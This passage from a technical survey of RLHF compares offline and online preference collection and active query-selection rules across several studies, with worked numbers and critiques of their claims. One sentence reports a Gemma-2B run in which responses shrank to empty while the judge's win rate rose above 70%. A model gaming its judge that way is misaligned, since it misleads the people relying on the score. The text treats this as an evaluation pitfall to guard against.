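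When the reference policy writes the second response in each comparison, the bound on the shortfall depends on the combined coverage of the old and new data. No prior coverage is needed if the exploring policy writes it instead. The algorithm then needs at most on the order of d²/ε² new labels to reach an error of ε, where d is the number of features, ignoring logarithms and a factor for the size of the rewards. The number of rounds grows slightly faster than d and is about 6,800 for the 768 features of the smallest GPT-2.

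Xiong and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter Open-LLaMA model, with a larger reward model in place of annotators. The offline dataset had 77,000 comparisons. The online learner started with 25,000 of these and could request 52,000 new ones, for the same total. This is a fairer test than adding new labels to a full offline dataset, which would change the amount of data as well as its source. Xiong and colleagues report that online exploration improved performance and that their methods beat DPO.

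Iterative training can also weaken the KL penalty, depending on the model it is measured from. Xiong and colleagues measure it from the starting model in every round. Kim and colleagues explain that if each round measures it from the previous round's policy instead, the same reward is counted again every round. Ten rounds with β = 0.1 then have the same effect as one round with β = 0.01, and the policy eventually produces only its top-scoring response.

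#### Old data as a smaller search

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, ask how many new labels the old ones save. Their algorithm, HPO, has nearly the same name as HyPO but does collect new judgements. At each step:

1. The current policy and a sampling policy each write a response to the same prompt.
2. A person judges the pair, and the algorithm adds it to the new data.
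3. The algorithm draws a fixed number of old comparisons at random and combines them with all the new ones.
4. It updates the policy with the DPO loss plus a term that lowers the probability of responses the sampling policy already writes, which encourages unfamiliar ones.

Bose and colleagues prove that combining old comparisons with newly collected ones needs fewer samples than purely online or purely offline training. They attribute this to the old comparisons removing part of the search that an online learner must do wherever the reference policy lacks coverage. The old data can help even if an offline method trained on it alone might produce an arbitrarily bad policy.

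In the running example, M = diag(100, 100, 100, 4), suppose the developer wants an effective count of 100 along every direction and can ask about each one separately. This takes 400 new comparisons starting from nothing, but only 96 starting from the old data. If the best policy depends only on the weak direction, however, it takes 100 starting from nothing and 96 starting from the old data. The 300 old comparisons along the strong directions then save nothing, although they make up nearly all of the dataset.

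#### When the old answers are unreliable

Old comparisons may also come from an annotator who judged badly. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes an annotator's competence using β, the consistency from the earlier model of annotators, and λ, which measures how well the annotator knows the true reward. The annotator's own preference vector differs from the true θ by a random error with standard deviation 1/λ in each weight.

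At λ = 2, that standard deviation is 0.5. Suppose such an annotator, with β = 1, has judged 100 closely matched pairs along one direction. The answers determine the annotator's own weight to within about 0.2, but the true weight only to within about 0.54. They are as informative about the true weight as about 14 answers from someone who knows the reward exactly, and more answers from this annotator can never raise that number above 16.

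The algorithm Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL) starts with a probability distribution over the reward and over how the environment responds to actions, and updates it with the old comparisons. In each online episode, it draws two samples from the distribution, each a possible reward and environment. It computes the best policy for each sample, runs both policies, collects a comparison of the two trajectories and updates the distribution with the result.

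This procedure tends to explore coverage gaps without computing a selection score. If the distribution has the same standard errors as the running example, two draws typically differ by about 1.4 in the weak weight and 0.28 in each strong one. The two policies therefore differ mainly along the weak direction, provided that direction affects which actions they choose.

The bound on PSPL's shortfall is proportional to

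√((aδ + bε²) / K),

where K is the number of new comparisons. Here δ limits the chance that the policy learned from the old data alone falls more than ε short of the best, and a and b depend on the size of the problem, with a also containing a logarithm of K. If ε is small and better old data reduce δ from 0.4 to 0.1, a quarter as many new comparisons give roughly the same bound. If the old data are nearly useless, δ stays close to 1 and they save very little.

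Agnihotri and colleagues report that old data consistently reduced the shortfall, and reduced it much more when the learner knew the annotator's competence. The benefit also grew as the annotator's competence approached an expert's. In their theory, the same annotator also answers the online questions. Asking the same person repeatedly cannot reveal a fixed error in that person's own preferences, though new comparisons from someone else could.

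Agnihotri concludes from a comparison with DPO that on-policy learning is necessary for the best results when the starting policy is far from the best one.

### Efficient exploration with Gemma

The largest reported saving comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained 9-billion-parameter Gemma models on 200,000 prompts about writing, coding, mathematics and many other subjects. They kept another 1,000 prompts for tuning and 1,000 for the final evaluation.

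A simulator answered the questions in place of people during the experiment. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on real human feedback, scored each response, and the BTL model turned the two scores into a random choice. The same simulator judged the final models against the starting one. Asghari and colleagues compared four algorithms, each using one label per prompt.

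| Algorithm | Source of responses | Pair to label | When the policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Two random samples | After all labels arrive |
| Periodic | Latest retrained model | Two random samples | Every 25,600 labels |
| Online | Current model | Random two of sixteen | Every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | Current model | Most informative two of sixteen | Every 64 labels |

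Periodic training resets the reward model and the policy to their initial parameters each time, then fits them to all the data so far. The two online algorithms instead keep adjusting the same models.

The information-directed algorithm turns the reward model into an epistemic neural network by adding 100 pairs of small networks. Each pair has one fixed network and one trained network, and produces its own estimate of the reward. For any two of the sixteen responses, the algorithm calculates the probability that one beats the other under each of the 100 estimates. It requests a label for the two responses where this probability has the highest variance. For a prompt about the sentiment of a sentence, the least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

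The information-directed algorithm used fewer than 20,000 labels to reach the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000, a reduction of more than tenfold. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on active exploration reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five.

#### Dividing up the gain

The tenfold figure combines the effects of two changes. Moving from offline to online training adds fresh responses and frequent updates, and moving from online to information-directed training adds the selection of informative pairs. Asghari and colleagues conclude that both changes give enormous gains, and they plot a separate curve for each algorithm. But they give a number only for the combined saving, so the tenfold figure can't be used to estimate what on-policy labels achieve without selection.

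The step to information-directed training is the cleaner comparison of the two, because both algorithms draw sixteen responses from the current model and update after every 64 labels. Their reward models also have different final layers, but Asghari and colleagues found that larger final layers didn't help the other algorithms.

Moving from offline to online training changes much more. For every 64 labels, the offline algorithm trains the policy on 128 randomly sampled ordered pairs of responses. The online algorithm uses 512 pairs, many chosen because the reward model ranks one response far above the other. These extra pairs need no labels, so an offline learner could use them too.

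The online algorithm also adds a small positive constant, an "affirmative nudge", to the training signal for each response. Without it, performance collapsed partway through training, and lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier checkpoint gave worse results. Asghari and colleagues developed all four algorithms by trial and error, so the size of the gain may also depend on how much effort they put into each.

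Periodic training can't help separate these effects at the headline budget of 20,000 labels, because its first update comes after 25,600. Until then, it collects responses from the starting model, exactly as offline training does.

#### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels with their algorithm would match a billion with offline training. They fitted a curve to each method's win rate,

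w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted separately for each method. The experiments stop at 200,000 prompts, so the offline curve has to hold over a range 5,000 times longer than the data.

The projection is very sensitive to the exponents. The information-directed algorithm goes from 20,000 to a million labels, a factor of 50, while offline training goes from 200,000 to a billion, a factor of 5,000. For the two methods to perform equally at both points, the exponent b for the information-directed algorithm has to be about 2.2 times the offline one. If the true ratio were 1.8, offline training would need about 230 times as many labels to match the algorithm at a million labels, rather than 1,000 times as many. At a ratio of 1.5, it would need about 70 times as many. The formula also assumes that every method would eventually win every comparison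 with the starting model. If offline training levels off earlier, even a billion labels might not be enough, but if the information-directed algorithm levels off, its advantage could shrink.

### What people compare and when the model learns

On-policy collection changes both which responses people compare and when the model learns from their answers. In Kim and colleagues' theory, the benefit comes entirely from the responses, since each update matters only because it produces a better next batch. Large networks trained step by step may also benefit from the timing, because frequent updates let the reward model correct an error before the policy has moved far in the wrong direction.

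A replay experiment could separate the effect of the comparisons from the effect of their timing. The developer would save every comparison that an online run collects, then train a fresh copy of the starting model on the whole set as a fixed dataset. If the offline copy did as well as the online one, the benefit would come from the comparisons, and the developer could reuse them for later training runs. If it did worse, the timing would matter too. The opposite test would update the model after every 64 labels but always collect labels on responses from the starting model. None of the four algorithms in the Gemma experiment uses either setup.

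Both tests should use the same number of policy updates, the same method of choosing training pairs and the same KL penalty. Otherwise an offline learner could lose for reasons unrelated to its labels, as DPO did against HyPO.

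## Do targeted queries beat randomly chosen ones?

A developer who already has offline data needs to know how much better the result is when targeted comparisons are added to that data instead of the same number of random ones. Most experiments on selection start from an empty dataset, and many change the responses or the training schedule along with the selection rule. In the Gemma experiments, for example, information-directed selection beat random pairs from the same model, but the tenfold saving also included the effect of switching to online training.

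### Random queries from the same offline start

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test. Two learners start with 20% of the data as their offline set, pool it across similar annotators, and then collect 500 new comparisons for one test annotator. ADA-Off-C²PL chooses those 500 by its determinant rule, and the other learner chooses them at random. A third learner, APO, targets its queries but has no offline data. The table gives each learner's suboptimality gap as a multiple of ADA-Off-C²PL's, averaged over 20 runs.

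| Offline data | New queries | Reddit TL;DR | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Targeted (ADA-Off-C²PL) | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | Random | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| No | Targeted (APO) | 8.1 | 2.4 |

These ratios correspond to the reported improvements of 57.5% and 18.0% over random queries, and of 87.6% and 58.7% over APO. On both datasets, the offline data helped more than the targeting. A learner with offline data and random queries had a gap about 71% smaller than APO's on Reddit and 50% smaller on the synthetic data. But it also had far more comparisons than APO, which had 500. With either random or targeted queries, the learner could also use 200 offline comparisons from each linked annotator, or about 8,000 if all 40 were linked.

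In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, Liu and colleagues claim an improvement of at least 57.5% over baselines. In the 2025 version, 57.5% is the smallest improvement on the Reddit dataset, but the results on synthetic data include the 18.0% above and a 3.4% improvement over a purely offline baseline. The claim therefore doesn't hold for both datasets unless the experiments have changed.

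The synthetic data have no built-in coverage gap, because Liu and colleagues draw every feature difference from a distribution that covers all 768 directions equally. Real summaries probably differ much more along some directions than others. The theory predicts a smaller benefit from targeting when there is no coverage gap, which matches the result. This match is weak support for the theory, since the two datasets also differ in many other ways.

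### What the Reddit result measures

The theory doesn't predict the Reddit result for an annotator without links. That person's 200 offline comparisons leave at least 568 of the 768 directions empty, and at least 68 are still empty after 500 more queries. Because d* is at least 568, the lemma doesn't guarantee any rise in the smallest eigenvalue.

Pooling could change this. If all 40 annotators were linked, their 8,000 comparisons could give every direction some coverage, and 500 random queries would add only about 6% to a typical direction's count. That would explain why the random learner made little progress, as Liu and colleagues report. Targeted queries could still multiply the counts in the weakest directions.

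The outcome measure is a bigger problem. As in the offline experiment, the "best" policy comes from a logistic regression on the full dataset. If that regression used only the test annotator's 1,000 answers, it had too few to estimate 768 weights reliably. A theorem by Thomas Cover (1965) implies that when there are fewer than about two answers per feature, some set of weights will usually reproduce every answer, even if the annotator chose at random. The "best" policy would then be very noisy. If the regression used everyone's answers, the policy would be less noisy but would no longer describe that annotator's preferences.

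Either way, the measure may favour targeting. The determinant rule selects comparisons that strongly influence a regression, so it can quickly bring an estimate close to the full-data fit. The estimate would also reproduce the errors in that fit.

The source of the 500 answers also matters. If they came from the annotator's 800 remaining judgements, a random selection of 500 pairs would share about 312 with the targeted selection, and a gap 2.4 times as large would be a surprisingly big effect for the other 188 to produce. If the learner could instead ask about any pair, a fitted model would have had to supply the answers, because the annotator had not judged most of those pairs.

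Liu and colleagues describe the random baseline in one place as the offline algorithm trained on random samples, and in another as the same offline start followed by random selection. The offline algorithm chooses its policy pessimistically, while ADA-Off-C²PL does not. If the baseline kept this pessimistic step, that could also explain part of its disadvantage.

The learner in this experiment fitted weights to fixed embeddings and picked the summary with the highest estimated reward. No language model was trained, so the result is about how quickly a learner can estimate a linear reward. It doesn't show whether a model trained on the new comparisons would write better summaries.

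### Selecting pairs with a large quality gap

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues did train language models on the selected comparisons in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (ICML, 2026). Their learner starts from an empty dataset. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models from 12 families write one response each. An ensemble of small networks estimates each response's reward and the uncertainty of that estimate. The selection rule picks two of the 30 responses, a judge compares them, and the ensemble retrains after each batch.

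The paper introduces two rules that select pairs of responses with a large predicted difference in quality. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible difference, using the upper end of one response's reward range and the lower end of the other's. Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS) draws two sets of random rewards consistent with the ensemble's uncertainty, then pairs the best response under one set with the worst under the other.

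Suppose the ensemble gives these estimates for four responses.

| Response | Estimated reward | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −1.5 to 0.5 |
| D | −1.0 | −1.2 to −0.8 |

DeltaUCB picks B and C because B's reward could be as high as 2.5 and C's as low as −1.5. InfoMax, an existing rule based only on uncertainty, picks A and B because the chance that A wins could be anywhere from 31% to 86%, the widest range for any pair. Two other rules, DTS and MaxMinLCB, come from research on finding the best option through repeated comparisons. DTS, for instance, draws two sets of rewards and takes the best response under each, so it tends to compare two good responses.

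Melikidze and colleagues also tested four rules that don't use the ensemble. One picks two responses at random. The UltraFeedback rule has the judge score four random responses and pairs the best with one of the other three. MaxMin has the judge score all 30 and pairs the best with the worst. DeltaQwen always treats the answer from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 as better than the answer from the 0.6-billion-parameter version, without asking a judge.

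They then used each dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model with DPO and a separate reward model. The benchmark average for the DPO model covers mathematics, instruction following, TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2. They tested the reward model on RewardBench 2, which measures how well it distinguishes better responses from worse ones. The table shows improvements over the starting model in percentage points.

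| Selection rule | Responses judged per prompt | Benchmark average after DPO | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | +3.6 | +28.7 |
| MaxMin | 30 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | +13.7 | +10.0 |
| InfoMax | 2 | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| DTS | 2 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | +1.6 | +23.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +12.0 | +33.9 |

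Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points in the benchmark average and below 2 points on RewardBench 2 as noise. By that standard, both new rules clearly beat random selection on both measures. The three existing active rules did worse than random selection after DPO. More than half of DRTS's lead over random selection in the benchmark average comes from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers. DRTS's lead in mathematics is 3.1 points.

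DeltaQwen uses no labels or uncertainty estimates, yet it did slightly better than DRTS after DPO, so a large quality gap was enough for good DPO training here. The labels did help in training the reward model, where DeltaQwen did far worse than random selection. DeltaQwen also did much worse when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two related algorithms, IPO and SimPO, while DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best.

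#### Why lopsided comparisons can help

DPO can benefit from pairs with large quality gaps, even though Fisher information is highest for close calls, because each answer also pushes the policy towards the preferred response. When two responses are equally good, pushing towards either gains nothing. At a reward difference of 4, the push favours the better response 98% of the time, and that response is much better. Melikidze and colleagues found that DTS and MaxMinLCB identified good responses, but that their pairs lacked the quality differences needed for training.

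#### How much data the rules save

DPO gave better results with 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB than with 60,000 chosen at random, which is the basis for the claim that one-sixth of the data can be enough. Reward models needed about 40,000 comparisons to match the full dataset without active selection, a reduction of only about a third. Random selection also worked fairly well for reward models, which Melikidze and colleagues take as a sign that variety matters more than quality gaps when training them.

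A language model supplied all the labels. It scored each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, and the response with the higher average won. Melikidze and colleagues leave human annotation to future work.

Targeted queries save labels but require more computation. For 60,000 prompts, the 30 models write 1.8 million responses. A random learner could pick two models for each prompt before generating anything, and would need only 120,000 responses. The saving is therefore most useful when labels cost much more than responses, as they do when experts have to judge the responses.

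The method also worked on three other sets of 80,000 to 272,000 prompts each. But every run started with no comparisons, and neither rule accounts for whether a pair fills a gap in existing data. The experiment shows that selection can matter a great deal, but it doesn't test whether selection should target poorly covered directions.

### Little benefit with on-policy responses

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no benefit from active selection in online DPO. They used four models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each model first learned from example responses, then wrote its own candidate responses throughout DPO training. The selection method, Active Preference Learning (APL), has two stages:

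1. Keep the prompts for which the model's responses have the highest entropy, meaning that the model considers its own responses improbable on average.
2. Among the pairs for those prompts, select the ones with the largest difference in DPO's implicit reward.

The random learner draws pairs uniformly and has the same label budget. Oh and colleagues tested both learners on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The labels came from three reward models (DeBERTa, Skywork and Beaver) or from language models in the GPT-5 family. The judge that supplied the labels then measured how often the trained model beat its starting version. They tested 27 combinations of model, task and judge, with three runs of each method.

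| Judge | Combinations | Higher average win rate with APL | Higher average win rate with random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Skywork | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Beaver | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5 family | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 27 | 10 | 17 |

Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. With the GPT-5 judges, though, APL did worse than random selection by an average of about 8 percentage points. On general instructions, Qwen2.5-7B trained with APL won 49% to 52% of comparisons with its starting version, so it had hardly improved. When trained with random pairs, it won 53% to 58%.

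#### Fewer collapses with Gemma

A high win rate can hide serious damage to a model. In one Gemma-2B run with the Beaver judge, average response length fell from 206 characters to zero, while the win rate rose above 70%. The judge preferred empty responses. Oh and colleagues therefore also measured the change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

For Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task, training on random pairs lowered accuracy by an average of 9.6 points with the Beaver judge and 12.4 points with DeBERTa. With APL, accuracy rose by 0.1 points with Beaver and fell by 0.4 with DeBERTa. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may reduce the variation between runs when a model is prone to collapse.

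This evidence comes from very few runs. An average loss of 9.6 points with a standard deviation of 15.9 is roughly what one collapsed run and two normal ones would produce. The protection also failed elsewhere. On general instructions, with Skywork as the judge, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points on average under both methods. With DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points under APL but gained 1.1 with random pairs.

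#### Twenty times the computation

Choosing pairs and updating the model took about 181 seconds per cycle with APL and 9 seconds with random selection, a ratio of 20.2. Oh and colleagues consider the extra time hard to justify, and they are clearly right when a reward model can label pairs almost for free.

If an hour on a GPU costs $4, the extra 172 seconds cost about 19 cents, so a rule that saved even one careful human judgement per cycle could be worthwhile. However, APL didn't save any labels here.

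#### A narrow test of targeting

APL does not use the information matrix or any other direct record of which comparisons the learner already has. It also has no offline gap to fill, because all its preference data come from the current policy. The results are therefore evidence against this rule in online DPO, but they provide little evidence about zᵀM⁻¹z.

The details of the rule may also have hurt its results. At the start of training the policy is identical to the reference policy, so every pair has an implicit reward difference of zero and the second stage cannot distinguish between them. The entropy formula also sums log-probabilities over a response without dividing by its length, so the first stage tends to favour prompts with long answers. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active method, and they leave diversity-based rules to later work.

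### The theoretical case for not exploring

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* gives a theoretical reason why random queries may be enough. Its online algorithm draws a prompt at random in each round. The current policy generates one response, the reference policy generates the other, and a person compares them. The algorithm then refits the reward estimate to all the comparisons so far and adopts the policy that maximises J under that estimate. It never computes an uncertainty score or selects pairs for how informative they are.

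Under the BTL model, the total shortfall in J over T rounds grows only in proportion to log T, the same rate as for earlier algorithms that deliberately explore uncertain responses. The proof relies on the KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty has strength β, the best policy is at most e^(1/β) times as likely as the reference policy to generate any given response. The reference policy therefore occasionally generates every response that the best policy generates often.

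The argument has three main steps:

1. The shortfall in J is at most 1/β times an average squared error in the estimated reward.
2. Because of the limit on probabilities, this average is at most a fixed multiple of the corresponding average over the reference policy's responses.
3. Those responses appear in every round's comparison, and their total squared uncertainty can grow only logarithmically. This is the same kind of argument that limits the sum of the queried scores in APO.

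The limit is much more useful when the KL penalty is strong. Suppose the reference policy produces one response once in a thousand attempts, and that response has a reward of 1 while all others have 0. With β = 1, the best policy produces it only 0.27% of the time, so a learner that never discovers it loses less than 0.001 in J. With β = 0.1, the best policy produces it about 96% of the time, and a learner that never discovers it loses about 0.31 in J.

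In the second case, the greedy learner needs about 500 comparisons on average before one includes the rare response. A learner that generates sixteen candidates for each comparison would find it after about 63 comparisons, and could then select it because it is unfamiliar. Targeting can therefore save many labels even though both methods have the same logarithmic rate.

The greedy algorithm's guarantee includes a factor of e^(1/β), which is 2.7 for β = 1 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1. The paper attributes this factor to the lack of deliberate exploration and leaves open whether the factor is necessary. In a small simulation with six fixed responses and β = 1, which keeps the factor small, the greedy algorithm still had slightly higher total losses than the exploring algorithms.

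The theory also assumes that the learner has a finite list of candidate reward functions, one of which is exactly right. It covers single responses, not conversations in which each turn affects the next.

A coverage gap in offline data remains a problem under this theory. For a fixed dataset, the number of comparisons that guarantees a shortfall of at most ε is

(6/β) × e^(2/β + 1) × C × log(K/δ) / ε,

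where K is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the allowed chance of failure, and C measures how badly the dataset covers pairs of the reference policy's responses. C is infinite if the data lack a pair that the reference policy could produce. With perfect coverage (C = 1), a million candidates, 95% confidence and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 20,000 comparisons for β = 1 and about 10¹³ for β = 0.1. The paper's case against targeting therefore applies to new comparisons that include the reference policy's own responses. A learner restricted to logged pairs can't rely on it.

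### Comparing the studies

The tests differ in almost every respect that could affect the value of targeting.

| Study | Offline start | Source of candidates | Selection rule | Labeller | Outcome measure | Result relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Reddit | 20% of the data, pooled | Reddit summary pairs | Determinant | Reddit annotators | Gap to a policy fitted to the full data | Gap 57.5% smaller |
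| Liu and colleagues, synthetic | 20% of the data, pooled | Simulated feature differences | Determinant | Simulated annotators | Gap to the best policy | Gap 18.0% smaller |
| Melikidze and colleagues, new rules | None | 30 language models | Large predicted quality gap | Language model | Benchmark average after DPO | 7.4 to 8.1 points higher |
| Melikidze and colleagues, existing rules | None | 30 language models | Uncertainty or search for the best response | Language model | Benchmark average after DPO | 2.3 to 3.0 points lower |
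| Oh and colleagues | None | Current policy | Entropy, then reward difference | Reward models and GPT-5 family | Win rate against the starting model | Higher in 10 of 27 combinations |
| *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, simulation | None | Six fixed responses | Bonus for uncertain responses | Simulated | Total shortfall in J | Slightly smaller shortfall than greedy sampling |

### Which differences could explain the disagreement?

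Whether targeted queries beat random ones depends on the selection rule. Melikidze and colleagues compared rules using the same candidates, judge and training method. After DPO, the active rules, which all had two responses judged per prompt, scored from 3.0 points below random selection to 8.1 points above it. The rule also mattered in earlier experiments with human labels, where ensemble disagreement alone did no better than random selection, but BAL-PM, which added prompt variety, did better.

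The answer also depends on the outcome measured. In the same experiment, InfoMax was 1.9 points better than random selection for the reward model, just within the noise, but 3.0 points worse after DPO. DeltaQwen showed a much larger reversal. Han and colleagues make a related distinction by designing comparisons to improve the final policy rather than to estimate parameters accurately. Liu and colleagues measured how well the learner estimated a reward, whereas Oh and colleagues measured the result of DPO training, so both findings could be correct.

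Neither difference explains why DRTS and DeltaUCB succeeded where APL failed, since all three look for large differences in reward and used DPO in their main tests. The reason may be the candidate responses. Thirty models of very different sizes write responses that vary widely in quality. Responses from a single model are probably more alike, so a large predicted difference between them is more likely to be a mistake.

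For example, suppose prediction errors have a standard deviation of 1. If the true reward differences have a standard deviation of 3, a predicted difference of 2 corresponds to a true difference of 1.8 on average. If the true differences have a standard deviation of only 0.5, the same prediction corresponds to a true difference of 0.4 on average. This explanation is a conjecture, because neither study tried the same rule on both kinds of candidates. The studies also estimated rewards differently. Melikidze and colleagues trained a separate ensemble on the labels, while APL used the policy's implicit reward.

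Oh and colleagues propose that a model's own responses are already so informative that random pairs are hard to improve on. This can't be the whole explanation, because information-directed selection beat random pairs from the same Gemma model, and Lin and colleagues generally found an advantage for ActiveDPO with newly generated responses. Both methods are more direct than APL in measuring what the learner has yet to learn.

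The number of labels is another possible explanation. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) compares several sampling strategies and reports that random pairs become a poor choice when human labels are scarce. But scarcity doesn't explain why the two language-model studies got different results. The training schedule in Oh and colleagues' experiments corresponds to about 10,000 labelled pairs, and Melikidze and colleagues already saw large gains with 5,000 to 10,000.

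The size of the offline gap could matter most for a developer who already has data, but it is the least tested factor. Only Liu and colleagues gave the learner an offline dataset, and they did not vary how unevenly it covered the features while keeping everything else fixed. They found a larger gain on Reddit data than on balanced synthetic data, which fits the theory, but a difference in noise or in how they defined the best policy could also explain it.

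The effect of the labeller is also uncertain. On the harmlessness task, Oh and colleagues trained the same three models with labels from Beaver and from GPT-5-mini. APL had a higher win rate than random selection for all three models with Beaver, but a lower one for all three with GPT-5-mini. However, two of the differences with Beaver were about one point or less, and the third was for Gemma-2B, where random selection collapsed. Human annotators could change the result again, especially for rules that select close calls, because people may guess on those while an automated judge answers consistently.
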